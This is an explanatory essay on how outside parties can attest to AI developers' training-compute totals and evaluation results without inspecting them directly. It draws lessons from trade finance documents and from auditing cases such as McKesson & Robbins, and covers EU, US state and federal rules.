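# Third-Party Attestation of AI Training Compute and Evaluation Results Without Direct Inspection

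## What an attestation is and which AI claims need one

An attestation is a signed statement, based on evidence and stated criteria, that a claim about an event or a quantity is true. People ask for one when they must act on a claim they cannot check themselves. A bank pays for a cargo it has never seen because the shipping papers are in order, and an investor buys shares partly because an auditor has signed the accounts. AI companies now make claims about how much computation they used to train a model and how the model performed on tests. Regulators, customers, investors and foreign governments must decide how to respond to those claims, usually without access to the machines.

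Suppose a developer (the company that trained the model) tells a regulator that training took 8 × 10^24 FLOP. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an addition or multiplication on numbers with a fractional part. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model, under a stated rule for what counts. If 5,000 chips each sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, they would need about 46 days to reach the developer's figure. The regulator cannot see the data centre, which may be in another country, belong to a cloud company and hold other customers' work.

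The developer's reported total matters because it is 20% below a threshold in the EU AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs in a stricter class. If the true total were 10^25 FLOP, leaving out a fifth of the computation would produce the figure the regulator received.

A training run is a job in which software repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to fit data. Producing a finished model usually takes several runs: a long main one, shorter later ones to shape its behaviour, and often some failed starts. An evaluation is a test of the resulting model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes the usual procedure, in which researchers give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses to find out what it can do or to find problematic behaviour. An evaluation result is the score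 or finding from one test of a specific model in a specific set-up.

### From the event to the decision

The chips do arithmetic for 46 days, and other systems keep records while they run. The scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips, logs when each job starts and stops. Meters log power, and the cloud company's billing system logs chip-hours. The developer then condenses these records into a document, such as a two-page summary with one total at the end. The attester, a third party, examines the summary and some of the underlying records, then signs a statement. The relying party, in this case the regulator, reads the statement and decides whether the stricter rules apply.

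So there are four links, and each of them breaks in its own way.

Records of a training run can be incomplete even when no one intends to deceive. Part of the training may have run on a rented cluster whose logs another company keeps, or an engineer may have turned off logging to speed up a job. The people who keep the records can usually also edit them later.

An analyst who summarizes the record in a document can leave out jobs that should count. If the analyst exports every job tagged with the model's name, a job with the wrong tag drops out of the total without anyone noticing. The analyst might also count the run that produced the final model but ignore a failed start, which is correct under one counting rule and a serious omission under another. A forger would probably also tamper at this stage, since a two-page summary is far easier to fake than millions of log lines that have to match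 an electricity bill.

Then comes the attester, who as a rule sees what the developer hands over. The attester may lack the skill to judge it, may depend on the developer for income, or may have accepted too narrow a job. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope, performs its tests and issues a favourable report. (Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells assessments of this kind, so she has an interest in stricter rules about who may do them. The example is a fair one all the same.)

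An attestation can fail at the last step, when readers take it to cover more than it does. Desai writes that if major risks were outside the scope of the work, customers might mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement of the system. A regulator can make the same mistake with a compute statement that covers only one data centre, one model version, or the months up to March.

Careful work at a later step does not correct an error made at an earlier one. An attester who re-adds an incomplete log will get the same wrong total as the developer. Inspection avoids this problem because someone the developer does not control examines the chips, the logs at their source, or the model under test. Without inspection, the summary serves as a documentary proxy, a document that people accept in place of observing the event it describes, and the soundness of the regulator's decision depends on how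 closely the summary matches that event.

### Whose statement it is and how much work stands behind it

ISO/IEC 17000, the international standard for the vocabulary of conformity assessment (checking things against requirements), classifies statements by who makes them. The developer makes a first-party statement when it declares its own total. A second-party statement comes from someone with a user's interest in the thing, such as a bank that sends its own engineers to check a model before buying it. A third-party statement comes from someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. ISO applies the word "attestation" to all three, but regulators who ask for one generally want the third-party kind, which is also the kind that matters for the developer's figure of 8 × 10^24.

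Computer engineers use "attestation" differently. In hardware attestation, a chip uses an internal key to sign a message describing the software or configuration it is running, and no person or firm vouches for the message.

The term "third party" specifies who makes an assessment and very little else. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) lists several current proposals, including independent audits of particular uses, private bodies that certify models against specific claims, a single semi-independent testing organisation, government approval before release, and outsiders embedded within AI companies. A developer could truthfully describe any of these as third-party assessment, but a regulator would learn quite different things from each.

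Accountants have long dealt with this problem by using two assurance levels. The level indicates how much work the attester did to check a statement, and so how strong a conclusion the attester may draw. Accountants also offer a service called agreed-upon procedures, which provides no assurance. The main international standard is ISAE 3000, which covers assurance on matters other than historical financial accounts. In the United States, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes a parallel set of attestation standards. Agreed-upon procedures have a separate international standard, but the AICPA includes them in its attestation standards.

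| Kind of engagement | AICPA's name | Work the attester does | What the attester could write about the 8 × 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | Examination | Enough testing to bring the risk of a wrong conclusion down to an acceptably low level | In our opinion, the stated total is correct in all material respects under the counting rule in the annex. |
| Limited assurance | Review | Substantially less, mostly enquiries and plausibility checks | Nothing came to our attention that would lead us to believe the stated total needs material changes. |
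| Agreed-upon procedures | Agreed-upon procedures | Only the steps listed in the engagement terms | We compared 40 job records with invoices. 38 agreed and 2 did not. |

Reasonable assurance is high but not certain, and "material" excludes errors too small to change a reader's decision. Near a threshold, smaller errors can be material. A 5% error in the developer's figure would change nothing, but an understatement of 2 × 10^24 would move the model across the European threshold, so an attester has to take the threshold into account when setting the tolerance.

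The limited form uses a double negative deliberately, to report only that a limited check found nothing wrong. Readers tend to take it to mean "the total is correct", a claim the attester chose not to make.

An agreed-upon-procedures report comes on the same letterhead as an opinion, but it contains only findings and no conclusion. If 38 out of 40 items match, the reader has to judge from the two mismatches whether that result is good or alarming. This suits a regulator with technical staff who know exactly which checks they want done. It is nearly useless to someone who wants to be told whether the number is right.

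Most organisations that test AI models are not accounting firms and do not work under these standards. Evaluators told NPR that no standard governs how they deal with the companies they assess or what goes into their reports, although several have voluntarily adopted a set of minimum operating conditions called AEF-1. The relying party should therefore ask any attester, accountant or not, which of the three rows describes its work. If the attester can't answer, it is safest to assume the bottom row.

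A statement may also concern a single date or a period. One well-timed check can support the claim "On 1 March the cluster held 5,000 chips." The claim "Between 1 January and 31 March the cluster ran no training job other than those listed" requires evidence from the whole three months, which a single visit cannot provide. Accountants already offer both kinds of attestation under SOC 2, the AICPA's scheme for companies that hold other people's data. A Type 1 report covers the design of a company's controls on a given date, and a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period.

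Training compute adds up over time, so a statement about a single date cannot establish it. An evaluation result describes a model at one moment and can become outdated, because the developer may later change the model. Desai mentions a joint offering from the AICPA and a body called AIUC that addresses this by pairing SOC 2 examinations with technical tests of AI agents and repeating the tests every quarter.

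### Four things a claim can assert

An auditor would break the claim "Training took 8 × 10^24 FLOP" into what the profession calls assertions, four of which matter for AI.

Existence is the claim that this run took place and produced this model. Accuracy is the claim that the chip-hours, the rate at which the chips worked and the arithmetic are correct. Completeness is the claim that the total includes everything that belongs in it. Cut-off is the claim that each piece of work falls on the correct side of a boundary, which may be a date or the line between one model and the next.

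Every entry in a developer's job log can be accurate while the log is still incomplete. Suppose the attester picks 40 jobs from the log and finds a matching invoice for each. That is decent evidence that those jobs existed and that the log has their hours right. But even checking every entry this way would provide no evidence about a job that was never logged. To check completeness, the attester needs a source outside the log, such as the building's power bill.

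Cut-off can decide whether a model near a threshold crosses it. A developer might have two models, at 8 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and a preparatory run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP that contributed to both. Counting the run toward the larger model puts that model over the European threshold, while counting it toward the smaller one leaves both models under. Either way, every job exists, every amount is accurate and nothing is missing. Only the counting rule can settle where the run belongs, which is one reason an attestation without stated criteria is worth so little.

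The same four questions apply to a test score: whether the test took place on the named model, whether the graders scored it correctly, whether the developer reported every attempt rather than only the best of ten, and whether the test came before release, on the version that customers now use. If the answer to all four is yes, the reported result is accurate, but the model may still be unsafe. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative outside the specific settings of the test.

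Which assertion needs the most attention depends on whether the developer gains from understating or overstating. A company that wants to stay under a threshold gains from leaving compute out, so the main risks are to completeness and cut-off. Existence and accuracy matter most when a company is telling investors about a large training run, because it gains from exaggerating. Developers can have either incentive with test scores, since a high score on a coding test helps sell the product and a high score on a bioweapons test brings restrictions.

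Not every claim about AI can be attested yet. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that many properties of advanced models are difficult to verify directly, even for their developers, because techniques for reading a model's inner workings are not yet reliable enough. It also lists properties that parties could verify now or soon: the amount of compute and its split between training and use, the location of the chips, the origin of training data, and whether a developer followed its declared protocol for safety tests. An attester could check these against records, but no such records exist for a claim that a model "has good values."

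### What current rules ask for, and from whom

On compute, existing law runs almost entirely on the developer's word.

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative compute is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, which brings extra duties for what the Act calls systemic risk. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the European Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after meeting the condition or learning that it will. This notice is a first-party statement, because the provider both calculates the compute and reports it. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, demand documents, and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access that may extend to source code. NPR reports that the Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but does not require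 it.

Three American states have passed AI laws based on the same template: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, reports that all three require covered developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish transparency reports, and send state officials both risk assessments and reports of critical safety incidents. In Illinois, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the transparency report must summarise the developer's risk assessments and the extent of any involvement by third-party evaluators, so a developer that used none can comply by stating that.

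Illinois's frontier AI law sets a compute threshold of 10^26 operations and places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenues above $500 million (Cooley, 2026). Its thresholds closely match those in California's law and New York's amended law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A model at 8 × 10^24 FLOP is at only 8% of the compute threshold.

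Illinois alone of the three requires an audit. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, a large frontier developer must retain an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act and assess its internal controls, as Skadden describes the duty. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the civil penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, with the state's Attorney General as sole enforcer. Carahsoft, a technology vendor, adds in its summary of the law that the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and that a summary and a redacted report must come out within 30 days. (Cooley gives 2028 as the date the whole law takes effect. Latham & Watkins give 1 January 2027, with the audit following a year later, and that fits better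 with the phased duties the other firms describe.)

Illinois now requires an audit of whether a developer followed its own procedures, which is a real change but a narrower one than "mandatory AI audits" suggests. The auditor may well look at how the developer ran its evaluations, but as these accounts describe the law, nobody has to test the model again or sign a statement that a given score is correct. That is why NPR could report, months after Illinois had acted, that no law mandates third-party evaluations.

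The audit duty applies only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and each developer counts its own operations. A developer that understates its total to escape the law therefore also avoids the auditors, who are the people most likely to catch the error. This matters mainly for companies close to the threshold, since nobody would believe the very largest companies if they claimed to be below it.

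California began with the auditors instead. SB 813, which became law in September 2026, creates "independent verification organizations". According to the digest in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must act by 1 January 2028 on selecting and regulating them, and must convene working groups on standards. Designated organisations must then report every year to the agency and the legislature. The digest lists no requirement for developers to hire one. An early draft would have encouraged them to do so by presuming, in injury lawsuits, that a developer with a certified model had exercised reasonable care, but the digest of the enacted version does not include that provision.

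The companion law, AB 1405, concerns the registration of AI auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) records its passage on the same day. Its reach depends on what counts as a "covered audit". A 2025 draft that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed defined the term as an audit that another state statute already required, and SB 53 requires no audits. If the final text kept that definition, California has created a register for auditors of frontier developers before any state law requires those audits.

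At the federal level, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, a voluntary one-page document. Eastland reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that it carries no legal weight, though Trump called it "morally binding". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its four layers: internal controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the board to oversee both.

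The accord commits its signatories to independent assessments of "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", in the wording reproduced by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Whether monitoring works can only be judged over a period, but the clause doesn't specify one. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also doesn't set a single testing method or a common auditor. Desai objects that it leaves open who qualifies as an auditor and what independence requires, so two companies could keep the same promise with work of very different rigour. She is right about the text, since one signatory could commission an examination and another a short list of agreed-upon procedures, and both would have had an independent assessment. As in Illinois, the subject is controls, and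 the accord doesn't require anyone to attest to a FLOP total or a test score.

The companies have since accepted some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the signatories would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The auditor could therefore be hired a month before the standards it would audit against are in place. Congress has also been considering the FRONTIER Act, which Crowell & Moring describe as including independent third-party evaluation. If it passes in that form, outside evaluation of frontier models would rest on federal law instead of an accord signed by six companies.

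## How shipping documents stand in for goods

Merchants have relied on documents to trade goods since the Middle Ages, so trade offers the longest record of how well documents can stand in for the things they describe. The two most relevant here are the bill of lading, which is a carrier's signed receipt for cargo, and the letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay a seller who hands over specified documents.

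### One sale from order to delivery

Suppose a retailer in Chicago agrees to buy 40,000 cotton shirts from a maker in Chittagong for $1,000,000, freight and insurance included. The two have never dealt with each other. Whichever company goes first, by paying or by shipping, risks getting nothing in return. Neither wants to sue on another continent.

The retailer therefore asks its bank to issue a letter of credit, in which the bank promises to pay $1,000,000 in exchange for four documents: a bill of lading, an invoice, an insurance certificate and an inspection certificate. The credit adopts the International Chamber of Commerce's *UCP 600*, a private rulebook that binds the parties to any credit whose text refers to it. (GTR's *Banking Commission to focus on education after vote against rulebook revision* reports that 21 of the chamber's national committees rejected a new version, so the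 2007 rules will stay as they are for now.) After issuing the credit, the bank cannot cancel it without the maker's consent.

The maker packs the shirts into two containers. An inspection firm opens some of the cartons, checks them against the order and signs its certificate. At the port the carrier loads the containers and signs the bill of lading, which gives the ship's name and the loading date. An insurer issues a certificate for at least $1,100,000, because the rules require cover of at least 110% of the cargo's value unless the credit provides otherwise. The maker writes the invoice itself.

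The maker must present these papers within 21 days of shipment. A clerk at the bank then has up to five banking days to compare them with the credit and with one another. The details need not be identical, but they must not conflict, and the invoice has to describe the shirts as the credit does. If the invoice lists 800 cartons and the bill of lading lists 780, the bank may refuse to pay. If everything agrees, the bank must pay the $1,000,000, perhaps while the ship is still in the Indian Ocean.

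The bank recovers the money from the retailer and hands over the bill of lading. At the destination, the retailer surrenders the bill to the carrier and collects the containers. These are the last two of the ten steps in a diagram by the law firm Holland & Knight (2023). The carrier releases the cargo only in exchange for the bill, so whoever holds the bill controls the shirts. Banks like this arrangement because it gives them security. If the retailer goes bankrupt before repaying, the bank can sell the 40,000 shirts.

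### What each signer has seen

Nobody at the bank has seen the shirts. The people who issued the documents have each seen something, but most have seen less than a reader might assume.

| Paper | Who issues it | What the issuer knows at first hand | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill of lading | Carrier | Two sealed containers went aboard a named ship on a given date | What is inside them |
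| Invoice | Seller | Everything | Anything the seller wants to hide |
| Insurance certificate | Insurer | The terms of the cover | Whether there is anything to insure |
| Inspection certificate | Inspection firm | The contents of the cartons it opened | The other cartons, and anything that happened after the inspector left |

The bill of lading is good evidence that two containers left Chittagong, but very poor evidence that they held shirts. A carrier does not open a sealed container, so it writes "said by shipper to contain" in front of the description, and only the maker's word supports "40,000 cotton shirts". UCP 600 allows banks to accept bills in that form. It also requires the bill to be "clean", but this only means that the carrier noted no defect in the goods or their packaging, so a carrier can honestly issue a clean bill that lists shirts when the containers hold rags.

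Carriers are responsible for what they state about the things they saw. Under English law since 1992, a buyer who lawfully holds a signed bill of lading can treat it as conclusive evidence against the carrier that the goods were loaded. A carrier that signed for a container it never loaded would probably have to pay the buyer for it.

The inspection firm is the only outsider who looked inside the cartons. SGS, the largest such firm, issues many of the documents that traders use daily, according to a guide to documentary risk from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. SGS paid for most of the guide. The bank does not check the quality of the inspection. If the letter of credit calls for an inspection certificate without specifying the issuer or the contents, the bank will accept any document that appears to serve the purpose. Asking for an "independent" or "qualified" inspector hardly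 helps, because under the International Chamber of Commerce's rules those words exclude only the seller.

If a retailer writes into the letter of credit that the cotton must be organic but names no document to prove it, the bank disregards the condition and the retailer gets no protection from it.

### Why banks ignore the goods

Under article 5 of UCP 600, banks "deal with documents and not with goods, services or performance". Under article 34, a bank accepts no liability for false documents or for the quantity, quality or existence of the goods.

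Banks pay on the documents alone because a clerk can compare four papers in an afternoon but doesn't know how to judge cotton. If a buyer's complaint were enough to stop payment, sellers would again face the risk that the letter of credit was meant to remove. *Fraud, Letters of Credit, and the UCC* (Flint, 2019) notes that in 1925 New York's highest court required a bank to pay when the documents conformed, even if it had reasonable doubts about the quality of the goods.

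Suppose the retailer opens the containers and finds rags. The bank has paid, but it can still claim its money from the retailer if it took reasonable care in checking the papers. The carrier promised only to deliver containers. The insurer covered only damage and loss on the voyage, and neither occurred. The retailer therefore loses $1,000,000, though it can sue the maker, or possibly the inspection firm if its inspector was careless. A lawyer could have worked out who would bear the loss from the documents before the ship sailed.

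Trade documents therefore allocate loss rather than establish facts. They fix in advance who must pay on which document, and who must then try to recover the money from whom. A bank that pays against conforming documents has not concluded that the shirts exist, so its payment should not be taken as evidence that they do.

### The fraud exception

Courts do let a bank look past the papers when the seller has committed fraud, but they have kept the exception small.

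In January 1941 Chester Sztejn and a partner agreed to buy bristles from Transea Traders, a company in Lucknow. J. Henry Schroder Banking Corporation in New York issued the letter of credit. Transea put fifty cases on a steamship and obtained a bill of lading and invoices that described bristles. Sztejn alleged that the cases held cow hair and rubbish, and he asked a court to stop the payment. The Chartered Bank, which was collecting the money for Transea, argued that the papers conformed to the letter of credit and that nothing else mattered.

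In *Sztejn v J Henry Schroder Banking Corporation* (1941), the leading case on fraudulent shipping papers, the Chartered Bank asked the New York Supreme Court to dismiss Sztejn's complaint before anyone heard evidence. Justice Shientag refused. He accepted that a letter of credit is independent of the sale behind it, and that banks should stay out of disputes over quality. But he would not extend that protection to a seller who had deliberately shipped none of the goods, when the bank knew of the fraud before it paid. Because he ruled before hearing evidence, he had to assume that Sztejn's allegations were true, and the decision did not establish what was in the fifty cases shipped.

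The judge attached several limits. The goods have to be worthless, since inferior bristles would still have earned Transea its money. The warning has to reach the bank before it pays. And the party presenting the papers must stand in the same position as the seller. If the Chartered Bank had bought Transea's payment demand in good faith, without knowing of any fraud, Schroder would have had to pay for cow hair. (Shientag also listed the issuing bank's own unwillingness to pay as a condition, although in Flint's account Sztejn complained that Schroder was going to pay despite the warning.)

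A buyer cannot block payment merely because it reasonably fears that the goods won't arrive. In *Grob v. Manufacturers Trust Co* (1941), a buyer of Chinese egg yolk powder asked the New York Supreme Court to stop a bank from paying because the bills of lading might come from Japanese ships that would never bring the powder to the United States. The judge assumed that the fear was well founded but still saw no ground for stopping the bank. He remarked that collusion between the sellers and the issuers of the bills would have raised an entirely different question.

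Some lawyers wanted the exception to be even narrower. Ellinger (1962), in a note on a later case, argued that bankers should ignore any fraud that goes beyond the terms of the credit. American law moved partly in that direction in 1995, when a revision of the commercial code replaced a vaguer test with "material fraud". Katz (2000), in *Informality as a Bilateral Assurance Mechanism*, reports that standards of proof are also high.

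Timing is probably the hardest part for a buyer. He has to learn what is in the cases and warn the bank before it pays, often while the cases are at sea. He will usually find out too late unless someone who saw the packing tells him.

### Most papers fail, and buyers pay anyway

Mann (2000), in *The Role of Letters of Credit in Payment Transactions*, found that sellers don't take the great care over their papers that we would expect if payment really depended on them. In the summer of 1999 he visited five banks in the United States and collected data on 100 transactions at each, half of them imports and half exports. For each transaction, he recorded whether the papers matched the credit, what any discrepancies were, and how the parties responded.

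The papers matched in 27% of transactions. In the other 365 or so, the bank had no duty to pay, but buyers waived the defects and paid in full in every case except one.

Mann relied on the banks' own notes of what was wrong, so some of the recorded defects may be the banks' mistakes. The sample was also narrow, covering five banks in one country in a single summer. But the introduction to UCP 600 cites global surveys in which banks rejected about 70% of presentations the first time. Defects can also be expensive. Bergami gives an estimate of A$305 million for losses from non-compliant documents in Britain in 2000.

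A letter of credit is meant to give the seller a right to payment, but in most of these sales the seller had no such right when the money arrived. Mann concludes that sellers value the letter for what it signals about the buyer. A bank knows its customer, and its willingness to issue a credit signals to a distant seller that this buyer will not withhold payment for illegitimate reasons. Mann calls the letter of credit a "verification institution", and in his main scenario the bank has checked the buyer much more than the cargo.

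Katz replied that a plain reference letter from the bank would send the same signal for far less than the $2,500 or so that banks charge on a $1,000,000 credit. He also calculated that for reputation alone to keep a bank from defaulting on that credit, the bank must stand to lose $1,000,000 in future profits. If a bank issues 1,000 such credits a year, would lose 5% of its future business after a default, and discounts future profits at 10%, it would have to earn $2,000 above its normal profit on every credit, which is most of the fee. Legal enforcement is cheaper, with an average cost of $1,000 per credit even if one in fifty ended in a $50,000 lawsuit.

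He argues that the strict terms matter because both sides can fall back on them. A buyer hears a lot about a shipment informally, from agents, preliminary documents and market reports. Little of this would stand up in court, but it is enough to decide whether to overlook a wrong date. The buyer insists on the exact terms if the news is bad and waives the defects if it is good, so a seller who has shipped properly can save money on paperwork. The bank has a reason to stop its customers from using small errors as an excuse, because sellers would charge more to customers of a bank known for pedantry.

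Mann's figures fit this reasonably well. Almost 60% of the defects were technical, and 28% were substantive. Over half of the substantive defects were late or short shipments, which may not have broken the bargain. But buyers refused only once in 500 transactions, so the data cannot show much about when they refuse. Katz's explanation is still the better one because it alone accounts for why traders write strict terms and then ignore them.

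Flawless shipping documents are weak evidence of a good cargo. A seller who has shipped bad goods cannot count on the buyer to waive errors in the documents, and so has more reason than an honest seller to make them perfect.

### Qingdao and Hin Leong

In 2014 banks and traders began to suspect that a metals group at the Chinese port of Qingdao had used duplicate warehouse receipts to pledge the same aluminium and copper to several lenders. A warehouse receipt is a storage company's written acknowledgement that it holds certain goods. The authorities sealed off the metal, so lenders could not count it. Citibank and the trading house Mercuria went to the English High Court over roughly $270 million of financing tied to metal at Qingdao and another port. In *Mercuria Energy Trading v Citibank* (2015) the judge held that Citibank had not delivered the metal to Mercuria by handing over the receipts,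 because the warehouse had not also acknowledged that it now held the metal for Mercuria.

A lender at Qingdao could have matched its receipt to a real stack of aluminium and still lost its money, because it had no list of the other receipts for the same stack. This is the completeness problem again, and a lender cannot solve it by checking only its own papers, however carefully.

Hin Leong, a Singapore oil trader, had no oil to count. Lim Oon Kuin founded the company in 1963, according to ABC News' *A Singapore oil magnate faces prison in a major fraud case*, and it collapsed in 2020. Mothership's *S'pore oil tycoon OK Lim, 82, sentenced to 17.5 years' jail* (2024) reports that he purportedly owed 23 banks S$5.5 billion at one point. After the collapse, court-appointed managers uncovered forged documents "on a massive scale", according to GTR's *Hin Leong founder jailed over fraud scandal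 that shocked Singapore*.

The criminal case concerned two oil sales that Lim had made up. Hin Leong told HSBC that it had sold oil to China Aviation Oil and Unipec, and asked the bank to discount the sales, which means to advance the money the buyers would owe. The company backed its applications with forged or fabricated papers. HSBC paid out US$111,683,939, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Founder Of Hin Leong Trading Sentenced And Jailed For Cheating* (2024). HSBC was in much the same position as the bank in Chicago, since it had papers but no cargo, although this was not a letter of credit. Restitution cut the bank's loss on one of the charges from US$56 million to US$29.7 million, and in March 2026 the High Court reduced Lim's sentence from 17.5 years to 13.5, according to Lum (2026), in *Hin Leong founder O.K. Lim's jail term cut to 13.5 years*.

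In an ordinary sale, the buyer complains if the cargo doesn't arrive. Hin Leong's supposed buyers had bought nothing, so they had no reason to complain. HSBC might have exposed the scheme by calling either of them, as long as it didn't take the phone number from Hin Leong's papers. Instead, the wider fraud emerged only after the company had revealed its losses and collapsed.

### When the papers are worth having

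The shirt sale has protections that these two cases lacked. The containers arrive within weeks and the retailer opens them, so it soon discovers a false description. The retailer also knows beforehand that it will bear the loss, so it has reason to choose the inspection firm carefully and name the right documents in the credit. Both companies also want to do business again next season, so a maker that ships rags stands to lose future orders as well as the retailer's goodwill.

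A finished training run clearly meets only the last of these conditions, since developers will have to face the same regulators with their next model. A regulator can't check the compute total the way a buyer can count delivered goods, because the model does not show how many FLOP went into it. Unless the attestation names someone who will pay if the total is wrong, the loss falls on people who never agreed to bear it.

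## How auditors judge events they did not see

Auditors usually examine a company's accounts after the year has ended, when the goods have gone to customers and some of the staff who packed them have left. An attester who starts work in June on a training run that ended in March is in the same position. Auditors work from the traces an event leaves behind, and their profession has settled views on which to trust. Under ISA 500, the international standard on audit evidence, they generally give more weight to evidence from outside the company than from inside it, and to evidence they obtain themselves than to evidence someone passes on. They also trust documents over spoken answers, and originals over copies.

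### Five procedures, from weakest to strongest

Take an oil trader whose accounts for 31 December show 20,000 drums of soybean oil at $200 a drum, or $4,000,000 in all.

Auditors can easily ask the trader about the oil. The finance director can explain how the warehouse works, who holds the keys and why stock rose in December, and auditors could hardly plan their work without such conversations. But the answers are weak evidence that the drums exist, because they come from someone who gains if the auditors believe them. Auditors also have the directors sign a letter repeating their main answers. The letter comes from the same people, so it isn't independent evidence, but it makes a lie easier to punish later.

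Reading the trader's documents is somewhat better. A supplier's invoice is stronger evidence than the trader's own stock sheet, because the trader did not write it. But the trader keeps both documents, and someone could have replaced either one. Auditors are not experts in forgery, and their standards have long allowed them to accept a document as genuine unless they have a reason to doubt it.

Auditors can also write to the warehouse company and ask how many drums it holds for the trader. This procedure, called confirmation, works only if the auditors control it, so they must find the warehouse's address themselves, send the request themselves and receive the reply directly from the warehouse. Some letters ask for an answer in every case. Others ask for one only if the recipient disagrees, and auditors then count silence as agreement, although the recipient may have thrown the letter away.

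Recalculation means doing the client's arithmetic again. Multiplying 20,000 by $200 checks whether the total follows from the inputs, but provides no evidence about the drums. Recalculation ranks high because the auditors depend on nobody else for the result, but that ranking is a little misleading, since a correct sum can rest on invented quantities. It is much more useful when one of the inputs comes from outside the client. Four drums fit on a pallet about 1.2 metres square, so 20,000 drums stacked three pallets high need about 2,400 square metres of floor, before any aisles. If the landlord's lease is for 1,000 square metres, most of the oil is stored elsewhere or does not exist.

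The strongest procedure is physical inspection. Auditors who walk through the warehouse on 31 December, count the drums and open some of them have excellent evidence that the oil exists. They still cannot see who owns it, which can matter a great deal, as the case of the metal at Qingdao showed. They can also inspect poorly. In 1963 lenders to Allied Crude Vegetable Oil, a New Jersey company, discovered that tanks they had accepted as security held mostly water, with oil floating on top where an inspector would dip for it.

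An attester cannot observe a training run that has already finished, so direct observation, the strongest procedure, is not available for the compute itself. The attester can still count the chips in the building, but the count does not show how they were used during the run. The best remaining evidence is usually confirmation from outsiders, such as the cloud company that rented out the chips, and recalculation from the figures they supply.

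### Sampling, and why it misses what nobody recorded

Auditors rarely check every record, so they draw a sample. If a share *p* of the records is wrong and the auditors pick *n* at random, the chance that they find at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 5% of records wrong, a sample of 25 contains at least one error 72% of the time, and a sample of 59 does 95% of the time. Auditors who check 59 records and find nothing wrong can therefore be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% are wrong. The total number of records hardly matters, provided it is much larger than the sample.

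Records differ in size, however, and one large false entry can do more damage than a hundred small ones, so auditors often sample dollars instead of documents. They pick dollars at random from the total and check the record each one belongs to. An entry worth a tenth of the total therefore gets, on average, a tenth of the draws. An attester could sample the FLOP in a developer's compute records the same way.

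This method detects overstatement well but understatement poorly. Suppose a developer records a job of 2 × 10^24 FLOP as 2 × 10^22 in a log that totals 8 × 10^24. At its true size, the job would make up about a fifth of the total, and 59 draws would almost certainly select it. At its recorded size, it makes up only 0.25%, and 59 draws have about a 14% chance of selecting it. If the developer leaves the job out of the log, the attester cannot select it with any number of draws.

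To find items missing from a client's books, auditors start with a list that someone else keeps and look for each of its entries in the books, instead of starting with the client's list and looking for evidence of each entry. For instance, to find unpaid bills that a company has left out of its December accounts, they go through the payments it made in January and check what each one was for. An attester could draw a sample from the cloud company's invoices and look for each one in the developer's job log. The cloud company's records may also have gaps, but a developer who wanted to hide a job would have to get it removed from those records as well as its own.

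Both directions depend on comparing each sampled item with something a forger did not produce. Without that comparison, a larger sample does not help auditors detect forgeries.

### McKesson and Robbins

McKesson and Robbins, an American drug wholesaler, reported assets of about $87 million in its 1937 accounts. About $19 million of that did not exist, including some $10 million of inventory and $9 million owed by customers. The company's president, who called himself F. Donald Coster, was a convicted swindler named Philip Musica, and three of his brothers worked with him under other false names.

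The invented business was a trade in crude drugs. On paper, the company bought them from suppliers in Canada, who kept them in their own warehouses until a sales agent called W. W. Smith & Company found buyers abroad. One of the brothers ran W. W. Smith, and his office produced the paperwork that a real trade would have generated. When Price Waterhouse, the auditor, compared these papers with the books, the two matched because the same family had written both.

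Price Waterhouse did not visit the warehouses or write to the customers, and auditing custom at the time did not require it to. In its 1940 report on the case, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, agreed that the firm had followed the accepted procedures in form. It blamed the failure on the auditors' lack of alertness and curiosity about the evidence they had.

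The company's own treasurer, Julian Thompson, became curious because the crude-drug department made good profits every year but never produced any cash. It always put the money into more stock. Coster had reassured him with credit reports on W. W. Smith, supposedly from the rating firm Dun & Bradstreet. In 1938 Thompson took the reports to the firm, which told him it had not written them. The company collapsed that December, and Coster shot himself.

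In 1939 the accountants' professional body, now the AICPA, made it normal procedure for auditors to observe stock counts and confirm debts with customers, wherever this was practicable and the sums were large enough to matter. A visit to the Canadian warehouses would very probably have ended the fraud. Letters to the customers would have been less certain to expose it, since the brothers could have supplied the addresses and written the replies.

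Documents that agree with one another count as separate pieces of evidence only if different people made them. A developer's job log, internal cost report and two-page summary may all come from one team, or even from one database. In that case, a match between them shows an attester little more than that the team copied its figures consistently.

### Wirecard

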